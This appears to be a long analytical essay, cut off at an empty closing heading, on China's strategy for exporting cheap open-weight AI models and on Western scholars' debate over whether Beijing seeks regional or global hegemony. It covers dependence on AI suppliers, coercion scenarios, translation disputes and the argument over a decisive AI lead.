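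Two other scholars doubt that selling cheap AI is enough. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, writes in the July digest from Sinocism that American dominance of AI is growing. He thinks the United States keeps promoting globalisation wherever it has an advantage, making other countries more dependent on it. Di recommends essentially the same method to China.

Nuclear weapons have made a clear victory between great powers almost impossible, but Wang Fan, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, thinks AI may change that. He still urges Beijing not to "advance rashly" and expects several powers to govern the world jointly, according to Sinocism's *Changes Unseen, Strategies Uncharted*. These expectations are hard to reconcile, because a country that could win a great-power war outright would have much less reason to govern jointly with others.

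In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, Cai Cuihong (2025), a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, expects "symbiotic competition" between China and the United States. The title refers to the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. She argues that AI sharpens the two countries' struggle over technology, rules and public opinion, but that they also share supply chains, security risks and research communities, which make all-out conflict too damaging. She wants China to build lasting advantages within these ties.

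Ties between two countries restrain both best when each can hurt the other about equally. China can cut off rare earths if the United States cuts off chips. Laos has nothing comparable to withhold, so its ties with China would restrain Laos much more than China.

In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai also explains where those lasting advantages might come from. She says that models spread easily, while chips, computing power, data and platforms remain scarce. A country could therefore give its models away and still control much of what people need to run them.

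### How users become dependent

No single Chinese strategist sets out the whole process, but together their proposals suggest seven steps:

1. *Cheap models.* Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, cost about $4 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text by which companies bill). Comparable Western models cost six to eight times as much, according to an essay by the analyst Agathe Demarais that the Chinese news site Huanqiu summarised.
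2. *Local developers.* Programmers build on what they can afford. An Indonesian researcher told Colville, for *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026), that the country's developers think Anthropic's Claude is better, but always choose the cheaper model.
3. *Standards.* Their software adopts the formats and tests that come with Chinese models, and other companies have to fit in with them.
4. *Data.* Users' questions and corrections show the supplier what to improve. A writer in the party magazine People's Tribune (2026) expects a lasting advantage for whoever controls the apps through which people reach AI and shapes their habits.
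5. *Cloud and chips.* Growing services need more computing power. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent claim 37 cloud zones in six places in Southeast Asia, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft have 30 in four, Colville reports.
6. *Training.* Engineers and officials learn the supplier's tools and teach them to their successors.
7. *The cost of leaving.* By now a change of supplier means rewriting software, moving records and retraining staff.

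The standards step has the most detailed plan. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, modelled his plan on the spread of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. Liu recounts in *Going Global* that the American military paid universities and companies to write versions for different machines. It then required every computer on its network to switch to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983 or lose its connection. Berkeley published the code in its free operating system, and researchers elsewhere adopted it.

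Liu wants China to do something similar through what he calls "code-as-standard", building its standards into open-source software and shipping them with robots and other hardware. This would bypass the committees where China is weak. In mid-2025 Chinese experts led only one of five working groups in the main international committee on AI standards, which has an American secretariat. China has since made progress in robotics, where it led the approval of an international standard for humanoid-robot data and chairs a new working group, according to ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026).

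But TCP/IP also shows how little control a published standard gives its inventor. China built its own censored internet on the American standard and developed companies that compete with Google. The United States gained a head start and a lot of influence over the design, but it could not stop China from using the standard.

Wide use of a country's AI models can still help it gain a say over rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at nearly one billion and argues that this presence abroad supports China's bid to lead rule-making through WAICO. Governments whose programmers already use Qwen would more easily accept rules that suit it.

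### What could Beijing withhold from Indonesia?

Suppose Indonesia's health ministry adopted Chinese AI to read chest X-rays in rural clinics. A few years later, Beijing demanded that Indonesia stop drilling for gas near the Natuna Islands, where China claims rights in waters that Indonesia considers its own economic zone. What Beijing could threaten would depend on how far the ministry had gone:

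| Step | What the ministry has done | What Beijing could withhold | When it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | Downloaded an open-weight model | The next version | As the old one ages |
| Local developers | Hired a Jakarta firm to adapt it | Help from the original engineers | Over months |
| Standards | Built clinic software around Chinese formats | Nothing, if the formats are public | Never, but leaving costs more |
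| Data | Stored scans and doctors' corrections with a Chinese company | The records, unless the ministry kept copies | At once |
| Cloud | Moved the model to a Chinese company's servers | The whole service | At once |
| Chips | Bought Huawei chips for its own data centre | Spare parts, software updates and newer chips | Over months or years |
| Training | Taught its technicians one company's tools | Courses and visiting engineers | Slowly |

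Beijing's power over the ministry would increase sharply at the fifth step. Before then, Beijing could mostly make the system worse over time. Afterwards, a company could shut down every clinic's X-ray reader in an afternoon. Indonesian police could occupy a Chinese data centre in Jakarta, but they could not force engineers in Hangzhou to keep it working.

Some invented figures illustrate how this would affect the decision about the gas field. The cost of leaving is the one-off cost of switching plus the extra price of the replacement for as long as the ministry needs it. If a ministry on a Chinese cloud would pay $120 million to switch and then $30 million more each year, leaving would cost 120 + (5 × 30) = $270 million over five years. A ministry that ran open weights on its own computers might pay only $20 million to switch and $10 million more each year, or 20 + (5 × 10) = $70 million.

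If the gas were worth $200 million over the same period, the first ministry would save money by giving in and the second by refusing. Beijing might not have to make the threat, since officials in Jakarta could make this calculation themselves.

If China had the most capable systems, most health ministers would probably find it harder to justify leaving them. If the Chinese model caught 95 of every 100 tumours and the best alternative caught 85, a country that switched would miss ten more tumours in every hundred and also pay more.

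Using this power would also hurt Beijing. Vietnam and Malaysia, which also have maritime disputes with China, would see what had happened in Indonesia and look for other suppliers. Beijing would therefore have good reason to save such threats for disputes it cared about a great deal.

Indonesia today is far from this kind of dependence. An employee of a big Chinese technology group compared his company's efforts there to putting ice cubes in a hotpot. A local partner of Huawei's cloud business told Colville that only about ten of its 60 to 80 customers were interested in AI models. Alibaba offers free training and tokens to university staff, but a former lecturer who worked with students from ten Indonesian universities found that the students used ChatGPT and that none of them used Qwen or DeepSeek every day.

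### What open weights give away

A developer can't recall weights it has published. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to abandon Indonesia, copies of Qwen would still be on computers in Jakarta, Singapore and California, and their owners could share them. This makes it hard to turn Di's strategy into political control. Downloaded models also needn't send China the data that Di thinks will decide the competition.

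How much this protects a country depends on what it uses the model for. A model from 2026 that reads X-rays well will still read them well in 2030, but one that defends a bank against hackers could be useless within months if attackers have newer AI. Beijing could therefore gain more leverage by withholding updates for cyber defence than for medicine.

Large models also need a lot of hardware. Colville gives the size of DeepSeek V4 as 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 31 billion for Google's open model Gemma 4. At one byte per parameter, loading DeepSeek's model takes 1,600 gigabytes of memory, or twenty chips with 80 gigabytes each, while Gemma fits on one. A ministry that can't afford twenty chips will have to rent them, so it can end up paying for a cloud service even though the model is free.

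An open model doesn't have to run on a Chinese cloud, since anyone may normally host it. But Moonshot requires foreign cloud companies to sign a separate agreement before they offer its Kimi K3, as Hou Hong of Peking University notes in the digest *Changes Unseen, Strategies Uncharted*. Hou thinks this could help Moonshot make money. The requirement could also let Beijing put pressure on foreign hosts through Moonshot, though a host that had already downloaded the model might ignore the company.

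Open weights can also spread ideas without any threat. Di (2025), in *China's AI Moment*, expects Chinese AI models and social media to let China shape the values of the people who use them. The Malaysian company Zetrix says it developed its Islamic chatbot, NurAI, with DeepSeek. Colville found that when NurAI was asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, its answer matched Beijing's defence of its policy. Developers can retrain an open model to answer differently, but they have to notice the problem and want to fix it.

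### Who pays for the price revolution?

Chinese companies have to decide how open their AI models can be while still making money. The Bank of Finland's research institute (BOFIT) said in August 2026 that the profitability of China's AI industry was weak because open models rely largely on future income. Alibaba has kept its newest Qwen models closed, and MiniMax has published a model under a licence that gives the company a share of commercial users' profits, according to Colville. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still committed to open models in June.

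The state could cover the losses, as Di proposes, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University complains that even Xi's four global initiatives need "real money" and trained staff. His remark appears in Sinocism's July digest.

Huang Yutao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences sees more promise in "token exports", where Chinese companies sell a model's output and keep the model on a server. This would give the companies a steady income and give Beijing a service it could cut off. But Huang writes in the August digest from Sinocism that the companies mostly serve foreigners from data centres outside China. They also have to divide scarce computing power between customers at home and abroad, and persuade foreigners to trust them with data.

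Closed services bring in more money and more leverage than open models, but they give foreigners less reason to choose China. Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, would keep even the strongest models open to foreigners. In an article summarised by Sinocism, Huang argues that Chinese AI has won the battle of "good enough and cheap" but not the battle to be strongest, and that Washington has barely begun to use its influence over allies. Chinese models will be safer from any coming blockade if programmers everywhere already use them.

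Cai prefers "tiered openness", with different rules for different technologies. The export controls Beijing proposed in October look closer to this than to Huang Ping's advice. Cai's approach could let China attract users with good open models and hold back the best ones as leverage, though she presents it as a way to protect important technology.

### Would the countryside join?

The countries that Di wants to win over have their own plans. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Huawei's AI chips and a DeepSeek model for a "sovereign" national system. Two days later the trade ministry said the government had not approved the project. Malaysia's 2026 budget listed Google, Microsoft and Amazon as AI partners, but no Chinese company. Colville also describes a Malaysian firm that trains its own models on American chips and learns from research that Chinese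 labs share.

African governments bargain in a similar way. In an article summarised in Sinocism's *Triangles and Chokepoints* (2026), Liu Ye of Tsinghua University points to the Lobito railway corridor through Angola, which the United States and Europe promoted partly to reduce reliance on China. The corridor uses track and port facilities that Chinese companies rebuilt, and its launch helped to revive interest in a rival Chinese-backed railway to Tanzania. Liu argues that China has historically been willing to let small states use its support as leverage in their dealings with the West, which is a much more relaxed policy than Di's land grab.

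Some in China also favour helping other countries become more self-reliant in AI. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), at Fudan, examine "sovereign AI" in Brazil and Indonesia, where governments want more control over the technology they use. Zhang and Chen recommend that China combine open models with local deployment. Cai says in her interview with Guancha.cn that China should not replace other countries' dependence on the United States with dependence on China. If Beijing followed this advice, it would gain friends and customers but would find it much harder to coerce them.

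According to Sinocism, Yang Ping, who edits the journal *Beijing Cultural Review*, fears that Chinese exports of capital and factories could destroy developing countries' own industries. China's strategy would then have "turned entirely into its opposite", creating a new dependency in the name of development. Yang was not writing about AI, but cheap Chinese models could similarly put a young software company in Lagos out of business if it can't sell below cost.

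Liu and Tan (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* that China is driven more by an inward-looking wish to fulfil its own ideals than by a desire for global dominance. Even if they are right, other countries could come to depend on Chinese AI because Chinese companies want sales and those countries' ministries want cheap software. A later government in Beijing could then decide to use that dependence.

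As long as American and Chinese systems are about equally good, governments can avoid much of this by buying from both sides, as Malaysia does.

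## Does China seek hegemony at all?

Di Dongsheng wants China to capture AI markets while it can, and Cai Cuihong wants it to avoid making other countries dependent on it. Western analysts disagree about which view is closer to that of China's leaders. Scobell and He (2026) complain that American analysts mostly debate what China can do and think too little about what it intends. Those who do study its intentions read many of the same speeches and party journals, but some find a long-term plan to displace the United States and others find old, mostly regional concerns.

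They all use "hegemony" in the Western sense, so China's promises never to seek *baquan* don't settle the question.

### A plan to displace the United States?

The best-known case for such a plan is a book by a former Brookings scholar who went on to work on China policy in Joe Biden's White House. Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, describes three Chinese strategies, each with military, political and economic parts:

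1. *Blunting.* After the Cold War, China tried to weaken the order that the United States led in Asia.
2. *Building.* After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to construct an order of its own in the region.
3. *Expansion.* Since about 2017, it has tried to do the same worldwide.

Doshi relies heavily on Communist Party texts. He collected them in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*. In his account, Chinese leaders adjusted their strategy to their view of American strength, and they have considered the United States a declining power since 2016, when Americans first elected Donald Trump.

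The regional part of this argument is stronger than the global part. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, calls Doshi's claims about global ambitions overstated and imprecise, and finds comparatively little evidence of a clear shift in China's behaviour. Doshi writes that China hopes to "set the terms for the twenty-first century", as the United States did for the twentieth, but this is his wording, not the party's. Xi has talked of China moving closer to the centre of the world stage without explaining what it would do there.

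Doshi also relies on the phrase "great changes unseen in a century", which he takes to express the leaders' view that American decline has given China an opening. According to China Books Review, the phrase became official in 2017, when the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi called it a guiding tenet of Xi's thought on diplomacy. Xi endorsed it the next year, and its use rose sharply as scholars tried to give it a more practical meaning. So the increase shows that the phrase had become official, but not what the leaders meant by it.

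The phrase can also express fear. It echoes what Chinese intellectuals wrote 150 years ago, when Western powers were defeating the Qing dynasty and the great changes were harming China. An official who uses it today may mean an opportunity, a danger, or both.

### How one translation became a plan

In a November 2020 study, the US State Department quoted Xi as telling the party to prepare for a time when China would take the initiative and "have the dominant position". The department took this as evidence that China seeks global hegemony. Xi had said it to party officials in 2013, and a party journal reprinted it in 2019. Hal Brands, an American scholar of strategy, cited the same translation when he complained that the debate over China's intentions was growing stale.

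The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston thinks the translation is wrong. In *Translation Matters*, he gives a literal version as "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". The Chinese word *youshi* can mean a dominant position, but official translators normally choose "advantage" in this phrase. The list also ends with the future, not dominance.

Johnston then checked how other people in China use the phrase. Officials and party writers had applied it to high technology in Hunan, Hohhot's development, students' education and curing laziness in young officials. Of 381 articles about Xi's diplomatic thought, only one contained it. It appears twice in a 2,700-page collection of Xi's public speeches, and not at all in three volumes of his speeches to the military that the party circulated internally. Johnston concludes that it is often just a "rhetorical fist pump".

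He shows that this phrase can't prove a plan for hegemony, but he doesn't claim to have ruled one out. At least one writer he found used the phrase about a state's power and security, and he accepts that internal documents could support the State Department's reading.

Official texts about AI raise the same problem. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making the country a *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation by 2030. The word can mean "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "the world's primary centre" and "a major world centre". Readers of the first version will see a bid for dominance, but France or Britain might share the ambition described in the second.

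### Could China lead only part of the world?

China could seek hegemony without wanting to replace the United States everywhere. Rolland (2020), in *China's Vision for a New World Order*, concludes that Chinese elites want a partial hegemony, exercised loosely over much of the developing world, in which countries would be free of Western influence and liberal ideals. A country would belong to this system if it was willing to defer to Beijing, whether or not it shared a border or an ideology with China.

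AI could serve this aim well, although Rolland wrote before the current AI race. A government whose ministries ran on Chinese systems would have a reason to defer to China, which would not need to station soldiers there or convert anyone to communism. *Widest adoption* might therefore be enough for partial hegemony, even if American models were better.

Rolland read official statements and scholars' work, and talked privately with Chinese experts. She gave more weight to scholars with reported links to the leadership, senior posts or grants from a state research fund. Such grants suggest that officials take a scholar's ideas seriously, but officials can later reject ideas they have funded. She reports that the party has asked scholars to supply the theory for a new world order, which makes their work better evidence than ordinary academic debate.

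She acknowledges that this method is limited because outsiders can't learn what the top leaders think in private, and many Chinese scholars repeat the official line or avoid speaking on the record. She also found that Chinese critics of the American-led order complain about it far more often than they describe a replacement. In 2016, for example, the diplomat Fu Ying compared the order to an old suit that no longer fits.

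Rolland fills this gap by reading mild phrases such as "mutual benefit" as cover for a harder aim. She may be right, since the party has good reason not to alarm other governments. But if we dismiss friendly statements as disguise and accept hostile ones as sincere, nothing Chinese leaders say could count against her conclusion, and only their conduct could.

### Ambition without the bill

Ryan Hass looks more at China's conduct, particularly its spending. He thinks Beijing mainly wants to revise the political part of the international order, which promotes democracy and individual rights, and to keep much of the rest. For example, it would like the UN to spend less effort investigating abuses of individual rights and more settling disputes between states. Hass is sure that China wants to help design the next political order, but he doubts that it will pay for one.

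Leading states have usually spent heavily abroad. After 1945 the United States helped to rebuild Europe, took on treaty allies and kept sea lanes open. By contrast, Hass finds that Chinese state banks have sharply cut their lending for Belt and Road projects, and that Chinese foreign aid has stayed fairly flat even as Washington has withdrawn. Governments in the Middle East see China as a useful economic partner but not as a protector. He thinks China has arguably gained influence in Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia in the past year but has lost ground in Latin America, while Japan and the Philippines have moved closer to Washington.

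There is some evidence on the other side. Kewalramani notes that China is the second-largest contributor to the UN budget, at about 20%, and that the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has approved more than $60 billion in financing. However, the UN sets members' dues by a formula based mainly on national income, so China's share reflects the size of its economy rather than its generosity. The bank's financing is mostly loans rather than grants.

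China is reluctant to spend on leadership, but the reason is unclear. It might not want to lead, it might lack the means, or it might expect leading to take fewer resources later. In an interview that Kaiser Kuo quoted on his Sinica podcast, Da Wei of Tsinghua University says he thinks China has neither a strong appetite for filling the vacuum left by the United States nor the capability to do it. Hass leans towards the third explanation, that China is being patient.

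The argument also depends on world leadership costing China roughly what it cost the United States, which may not hold for AI. A railway across Kenya costs billions of dollars and serves one country, but once a Chinese company has trained an open-weight model, it can give the model to Kenya and a hundred other countries at almost no extra cost. Data centres and protection against attack would still be expensive, so AI might lower the cost of leadership but not eliminate it.

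### The case for limited aims

David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan think Washington has misread China altogether. In the introduction to "What Does China Want?", which Pekingnology reprints, they describe China's aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited. They argue that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and that almost all its concerns are regional.

They used computer-assisted text analysis to follow China's stated goals over time in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, in its magazine *Qiushi*, and in speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They concentrated on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What China Doesn't Want*, a shorter article for the magazine Foreign Affairs, give some of the numbers:

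| What they examined | Number | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* articles with the phrase about East and West | 32 | The phrase is rare, and leaders use it largely to justify strengthening the state at home |
| Xi's speeches that refer to the United States, 2012–2024 | 176 | Cooperation is the dominant theme |
| Speeches by Xi, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, 2012–2025 | 290 | None expresses a wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone |

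They add that Xi often follows the phrase about East and West by denying that China wants to change or replace the United States.

Their historical evidence is about land. The Qing empire at its height covered 13 million square kilometres, about 3.6 million more than their figure for China today, and Beijing has not tried to recover the lost land from Russia, Mongolia and its other neighbours. In the 1960s it gave North Korea the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000 and has not tried to reopen them. Taiwan is the great exception, but China claimed it long before the island had chip factories.

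This record is a good answer to Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, who has written that China might turn to the Philippines or Vietnam after subjugating Taiwan. It is a much weaker answer to Doshi and Rolland, because a hegemon doesn't have to annex other countries, and the United States led Western Europe for decades without annexing any of it.

Long-standing aims can still disrupt the status quo. Stevens (2025), in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*, sees China as trying to recover a lost position at the centre of East Asia. Taiwan has its own government and army, so China would overturn the status quo by taking the island, however long it has claimed it. Kang and colleagues have much better evidence that China's aims are enduring than that they favour the status quo.

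### Which words did they count?

The results also depend on which phrases the researchers chose. Kang and colleagues found 32 articles with the phrase about East and West. If they had searched for "great changes unseen in a century", they would have found an expression that spread rapidly after 2017, although its meaning would still be open to debate.

A phrase can also be rare because leaders are being careful. Hass searched a database of Chinese newspapers and journals for "American decline" and reports that mentions in official news outlets have dropped steeply. He doesn't think Beijing has changed its mind about the United States. It may have toned down its language to avoid provoking Trump while American policy was moving in a direction it liked.

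Kang and colleagues write that Chinese leaders rarely mention ambitions for global leadership, but Rolland quotes Xi telling the 2017 Party Congress that China should become a "global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". One sentence from Xi's speech to the Congress has more authority than dozens of newspaper articles. Kang and colleagues could reply that "a global leader" is not "the global leader", and it helps them that Chinese has no definite article. But even on the weaker reading, Xi's ambition is for China to be among the most influential countries in the world, which is hard to describe as a purely regional concern.

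*International Security* published four letters about the article by Doshi and colleagues in summer 2026, with a reply from the article's authors. Gruffydd-Jones, who objected that the data show only what China says it wants, points out that the authors themselves call it "impossible to know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric". Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, who had criticised the word counts, also complain that the article seriously overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. They write that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has acted more often and taken bigger risks as its capabilities have grown.

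Pekingnology defends the article by asking why analysts treat China's hostile statements as honest and its peaceful ones as lies. The usual answer is that a government has an obvious reason to fake peaceful intentions, but it can also have reasons to fake hostile ones. Johnston remarks that professed Marxist-Leninists can hardly avoid saying that socialism will prove superior to capitalism, so such a claim reveals no more about China's intentions than a promise of friendship does.

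One of the newsletter's readers gave a better reason for doubt. Countries rarely announce that they want hegemony before pursuing it. Imperial Japan promised to free Asia from Western imperialism, and other powers talked about protecting their trade or reuniting their people. The reader meant this as a caution and didn't accuse China of secret ambitions.

### Do deeds settle it?

Analysts can also read China's conduct in two ways. In the South China Sea, China has built military outposts on artificial islands and sent ships into waters where its neighbours have economic rights. Kewalramani treats this as a breach of China's own principle of territorial integrity. Kang and colleagues call it bullying but not expansion, because the Communists inherited the claim from the government they overthrew. That government published a map in 1948 with eleven dashes around most of the sea, and the Communists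 later removed two of them, apparently to please North Vietnam.

In 1948, though, China could not have enforced the line against anyone. Today its coastguard drives Filipino fishermen away from their fishing grounds, and the age of the claim makes little difference to them. To clarify the disagreement, Pekingnology's essay usefully suggests asking whether China has become willing to use coercion over more issues as it has grown stronger, or has only defended its position on the same issues more forcefully.

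China's use of economic coercion is useful evidence on whether it seeks hegemony. Kang and colleagues accept that China often threatens other countries, including South Korea and Australia, but say it often does so when it feels its core interests are under direct threat. In a 2011 white paper, the government defined these interests to include sovereignty and territorial integrity, but also domestic political stability, the party's primacy and economic development.

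Those last three interests can be interpreted broadly. In 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. Australia had not challenged any Chinese border. If a request for an inquiry threatens the party's position, so might a foreign newspaper's report or chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square. A "limited" set of interests could then justify pressure almost anywhere.

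Chatham House (2025) observes that China uses military force mainly near home and relies on economic, diplomatic and information tools further away. This pattern is consistent with regional aims, but also with the loose hegemony Rolland describes, which would need few soldiers.

### More than one order

Some of the disagreement comes from treating "the international order" as a single thing. Johnston's *China in a World of Orders* (2019) argues that there are several, covering areas such as trade, human rights, military affairs, the environment and information. China supports some of them, opposes others and partly supports the rest. Hass uses this scheme of eight orders to explain that he means mainly the political one.

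More than one of the rival accounts can be partly right. Kang and colleagues can point to settled land borders and support for the UN, and Hass can point to human rights, where China wants to change the rules. A country might work to preserve the trading system because it profits from trade, while trying to stop UN officials from investigating its prisons.

But counting orders doesn't show whether China wants to lead them. The United States wrote many of the rules of world trade and was also the system's most powerful member. China could support every one of the system's rules and still hope to replace the United States in that position. It also matters which orders China contests. A government that accepted seven of the eight but rejected the one that protects people from their rulers would look moderate in a count, though a dissident would not consider it moderate.

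AI has hardly any established order to support or oppose, so it makes little sense to ask whether China is a status quo power there. China helped shape rules and institutions by founding WAICO, and it did not have to overturn any to do so. Doshi could call this expansion, while Kang and colleagues could call it ordinary participation in a new field.

### Is China's AI policy mostly about China?

If China's aims in AI are mainly domestic, a Chinese lead might be less threatening than Doshi's theory suggests. Liu and Tan think China pursues AI more to fulfil its own ideals than to dominate the world. They base this on a cultural interpretation of China's technology policy since 1949, which they divide into three periods. The state concentrated on military industry until 1978, then on modernisation through markets until 2012, and has concentrated on security since.

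They connect these periods through the "sage-king", the Confucian ideal of a wise ruler who leads society towards perfection. In their view, this tradition makes Chinese people more willing to accept strong state leadership in technology, and AI is a means of reaching an ideal future. They identify that future with *datong*, the "Great Union", an ancient vision of a harmonious society.

This may help explain why the government can promote AI so quickly with so little public resistance, but it is much weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders want abroad. Ranking domestic and foreign motives requires looking for signs of both, and starting from a theory about sage-kings was always likely to lead to a domestic explanation. The paper's account of the period since 2012 also fits poorly with its conclusion, because a government that treats technology as a security matter is usually thinking about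 foreign rivals.

*Datong* isn't clearly an inward-looking ideal either. The classical passage that made it famous describes a time when *tianxia* belonged to everyone. A leader inspired by *datong* might pursue it only within China, but he would need a reason to limit it that way.

The government's "AI Plus" policy for China's own economy is better evidence of domestic motives. China also has an ageing population and slow growth, which would be good reasons to want AI whatever its ambitions abroad. But a government that wanted to dominate the world through AI would also begin with its own factories and hospitals, where it would find its first customers and data, so either motive would lead to heavy investment at home.

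### What would change an analyst's mind?

Doshi and Kang predict different Chinese behaviour, which outsiders can observe. If Doshi is right, China should become more ambitious whenever its leaders think the United States is weakening. Kang and colleagues expect China's aims to stay much the same as its power grows. Trump's second term is a useful test because the United States has left international organisations and cut its spending on them.

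The evidence so far is mixed. Since 2025 China has launched the Global Governance Initiative, opened a mediation body in Hong Kong and founded WAICO, which looks like growing ambition. But it hasn't increased its foreign aid much, and its media have toned down their talk of American decline. *The Defensive Aggressor*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, recommends separating China's goals from its tactics and attributes the economic priorities in the latest five-year plan to long-standing concerns. Of the accounts above, Hass's fits this mixture best, because he expects China to offer new ideas and institutions while avoiding large expenses.

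Other observations would help to decide between limited aims and a wish for hegemony:

| What to watch | Would favour limited aims | Would favour a wish for hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| Core interests | The official list stays as it was in 2011 | Beijing adds leadership in AI, or the security of its AI networks abroad |
| Economic coercion | China uses it over Taiwan, borders and attacks on party rule | China punishes a country for choosing American AI |
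| South China Sea | China accepts binding rules on its own ships | China claims new waters or shuts others out of more of the sea |
| Spending abroad | It stays flat even when China can easily afford more | China pays for other countries' computing power and defence, and expects deference |
| WAICO | China accepts decisions that go against it | China has members adopt its rules and exempts itself |

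The spending test is the least reliable of these, because a government that sought hegemony but was patient might also hold back its money until it was stronger. Generous spending might not be a bid for hegemony either, so analysts would have to check whether China cut off countries that took its money and then voted against it.

Coercion over AI suppliers would be more revealing. A routine decision by Chile's tax office to buy an American model threatens neither China's territory nor the party's rule. If China responded by restricting imports of Chilean copper or cherries, it would be using pressure to gain a market and the influence that comes with it, which Kang and colleagues' theory does not predict. The case would be less clear if Chile had banned Chinese AI at Washington's request, because Beijing could then say it was defending its economic development, which China has listed as a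 core interest since 2011.

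## Would a decisive AI lead change what China wants?

Everything analysts know about China's aims comes from a world in which other countries can resist it. If China punishes Chile for buying American AI, for example, Chile can sell its copper to someone else, and Japan can call on Washington for help. Other countries would lose most of these options if China had a decisive strategic advantage, and Chinese aims that had looked limited might then expand.

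Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known warning about this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, each better than the best human scientist. He thought that if they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines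 and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

He expected China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American labs' methods. A Chinese leader who won could impose his will abroad. He could also make his rule at home permanent, since robot police and soldiers would never join a coup or rebellion.

Aschenbrenner has much less to say about what China would want. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he writes, and he concedes that the party might leave other countries alone. But he points to its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, and concludes that the free world would be risking everything. That record is a good reason to avoid being at the party's mercy, but it isn't evidence that the party wants to conquer anyone.

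Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory has a similar difficulty. Once the United States was sure to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the most dangerous technology. Beijing would therefore have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country with a decisive advantage, though Aschenbrenner doesn't want Americans to trust such a promise from China.

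### The argument since 2024

Aschenbrenner predicted that the party would "wake up" to AGI and make an extraordinary effort to build it. Chinese models have improved greatly since then, but evidence of such an effort is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's "AI Plus" plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one state project. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. The Jamestown Foundation, however, thinks general AI has quietly become central to Beijing's strategy.

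If Chinese leaders do expect AI to be like electricity, they have probably never decided what they would do with a decisive strategic advantage. Their current plans would then be a poor guide to how they would use one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) restates the case against a Chinese lead, warning that AI may let governments repress people without many human enforcers. The company wants tighter controls on chips, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. But it expects a less dramatic end to the contest than Aschenbrenner does, and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China gains power by putting AI to use faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap AI abroad.

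*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state that invented AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. A Chinese laboratory might therefore build the first superintelligence years before China could overrule the United States, if it ever could.

### Does the party want to rule the world?

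In *China Derangement Syndrome*, the blogger Arjun Panickssery argues that Americans who warn about a Chinese victory confuse three fears. The first is that China would overthrow Western governments. The second is that it would become so rich and admired that other countries would copy its system. The third is that it would become too strong for the United States to overthrow the Chinese government, which is a danger only to people who want to overthrow it.

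Panickssery finds the fear of conquest unfounded. China has one military base abroad, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. He also quotes Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who thought Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere while the Chinese do not try to convert anyone.

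Some of his history is too generous to China. He writes that China has never attacked a country that doesn't border it or tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means. But in about 1411 the Ming admiral Zheng He captured a ruler in Sri Lanka and took him back to China, and Mao's government backed communist insurgents in Thailand and Malaysia. China's military budget, though only 1.7% of its economy, has also been the world's second largest for years. Still, China has toppled far fewer governments than the United States.

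Panickssery raises the best objection himself, which is that China's restraint might reflect the limits of what it has been able to do. In 1895 a European might have dismissed American industry as no threat, since the United States had a tiny army and rarely acted outside its own continent. Three years later it took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain. Panickssery replies that the objection relies on a general view of human nature and government, not on evidence about China.

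One of his readers took the objection further, arguing that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily, with almost no losses and very little risk, then "obviously they would do so".

### What cheap conquest would change

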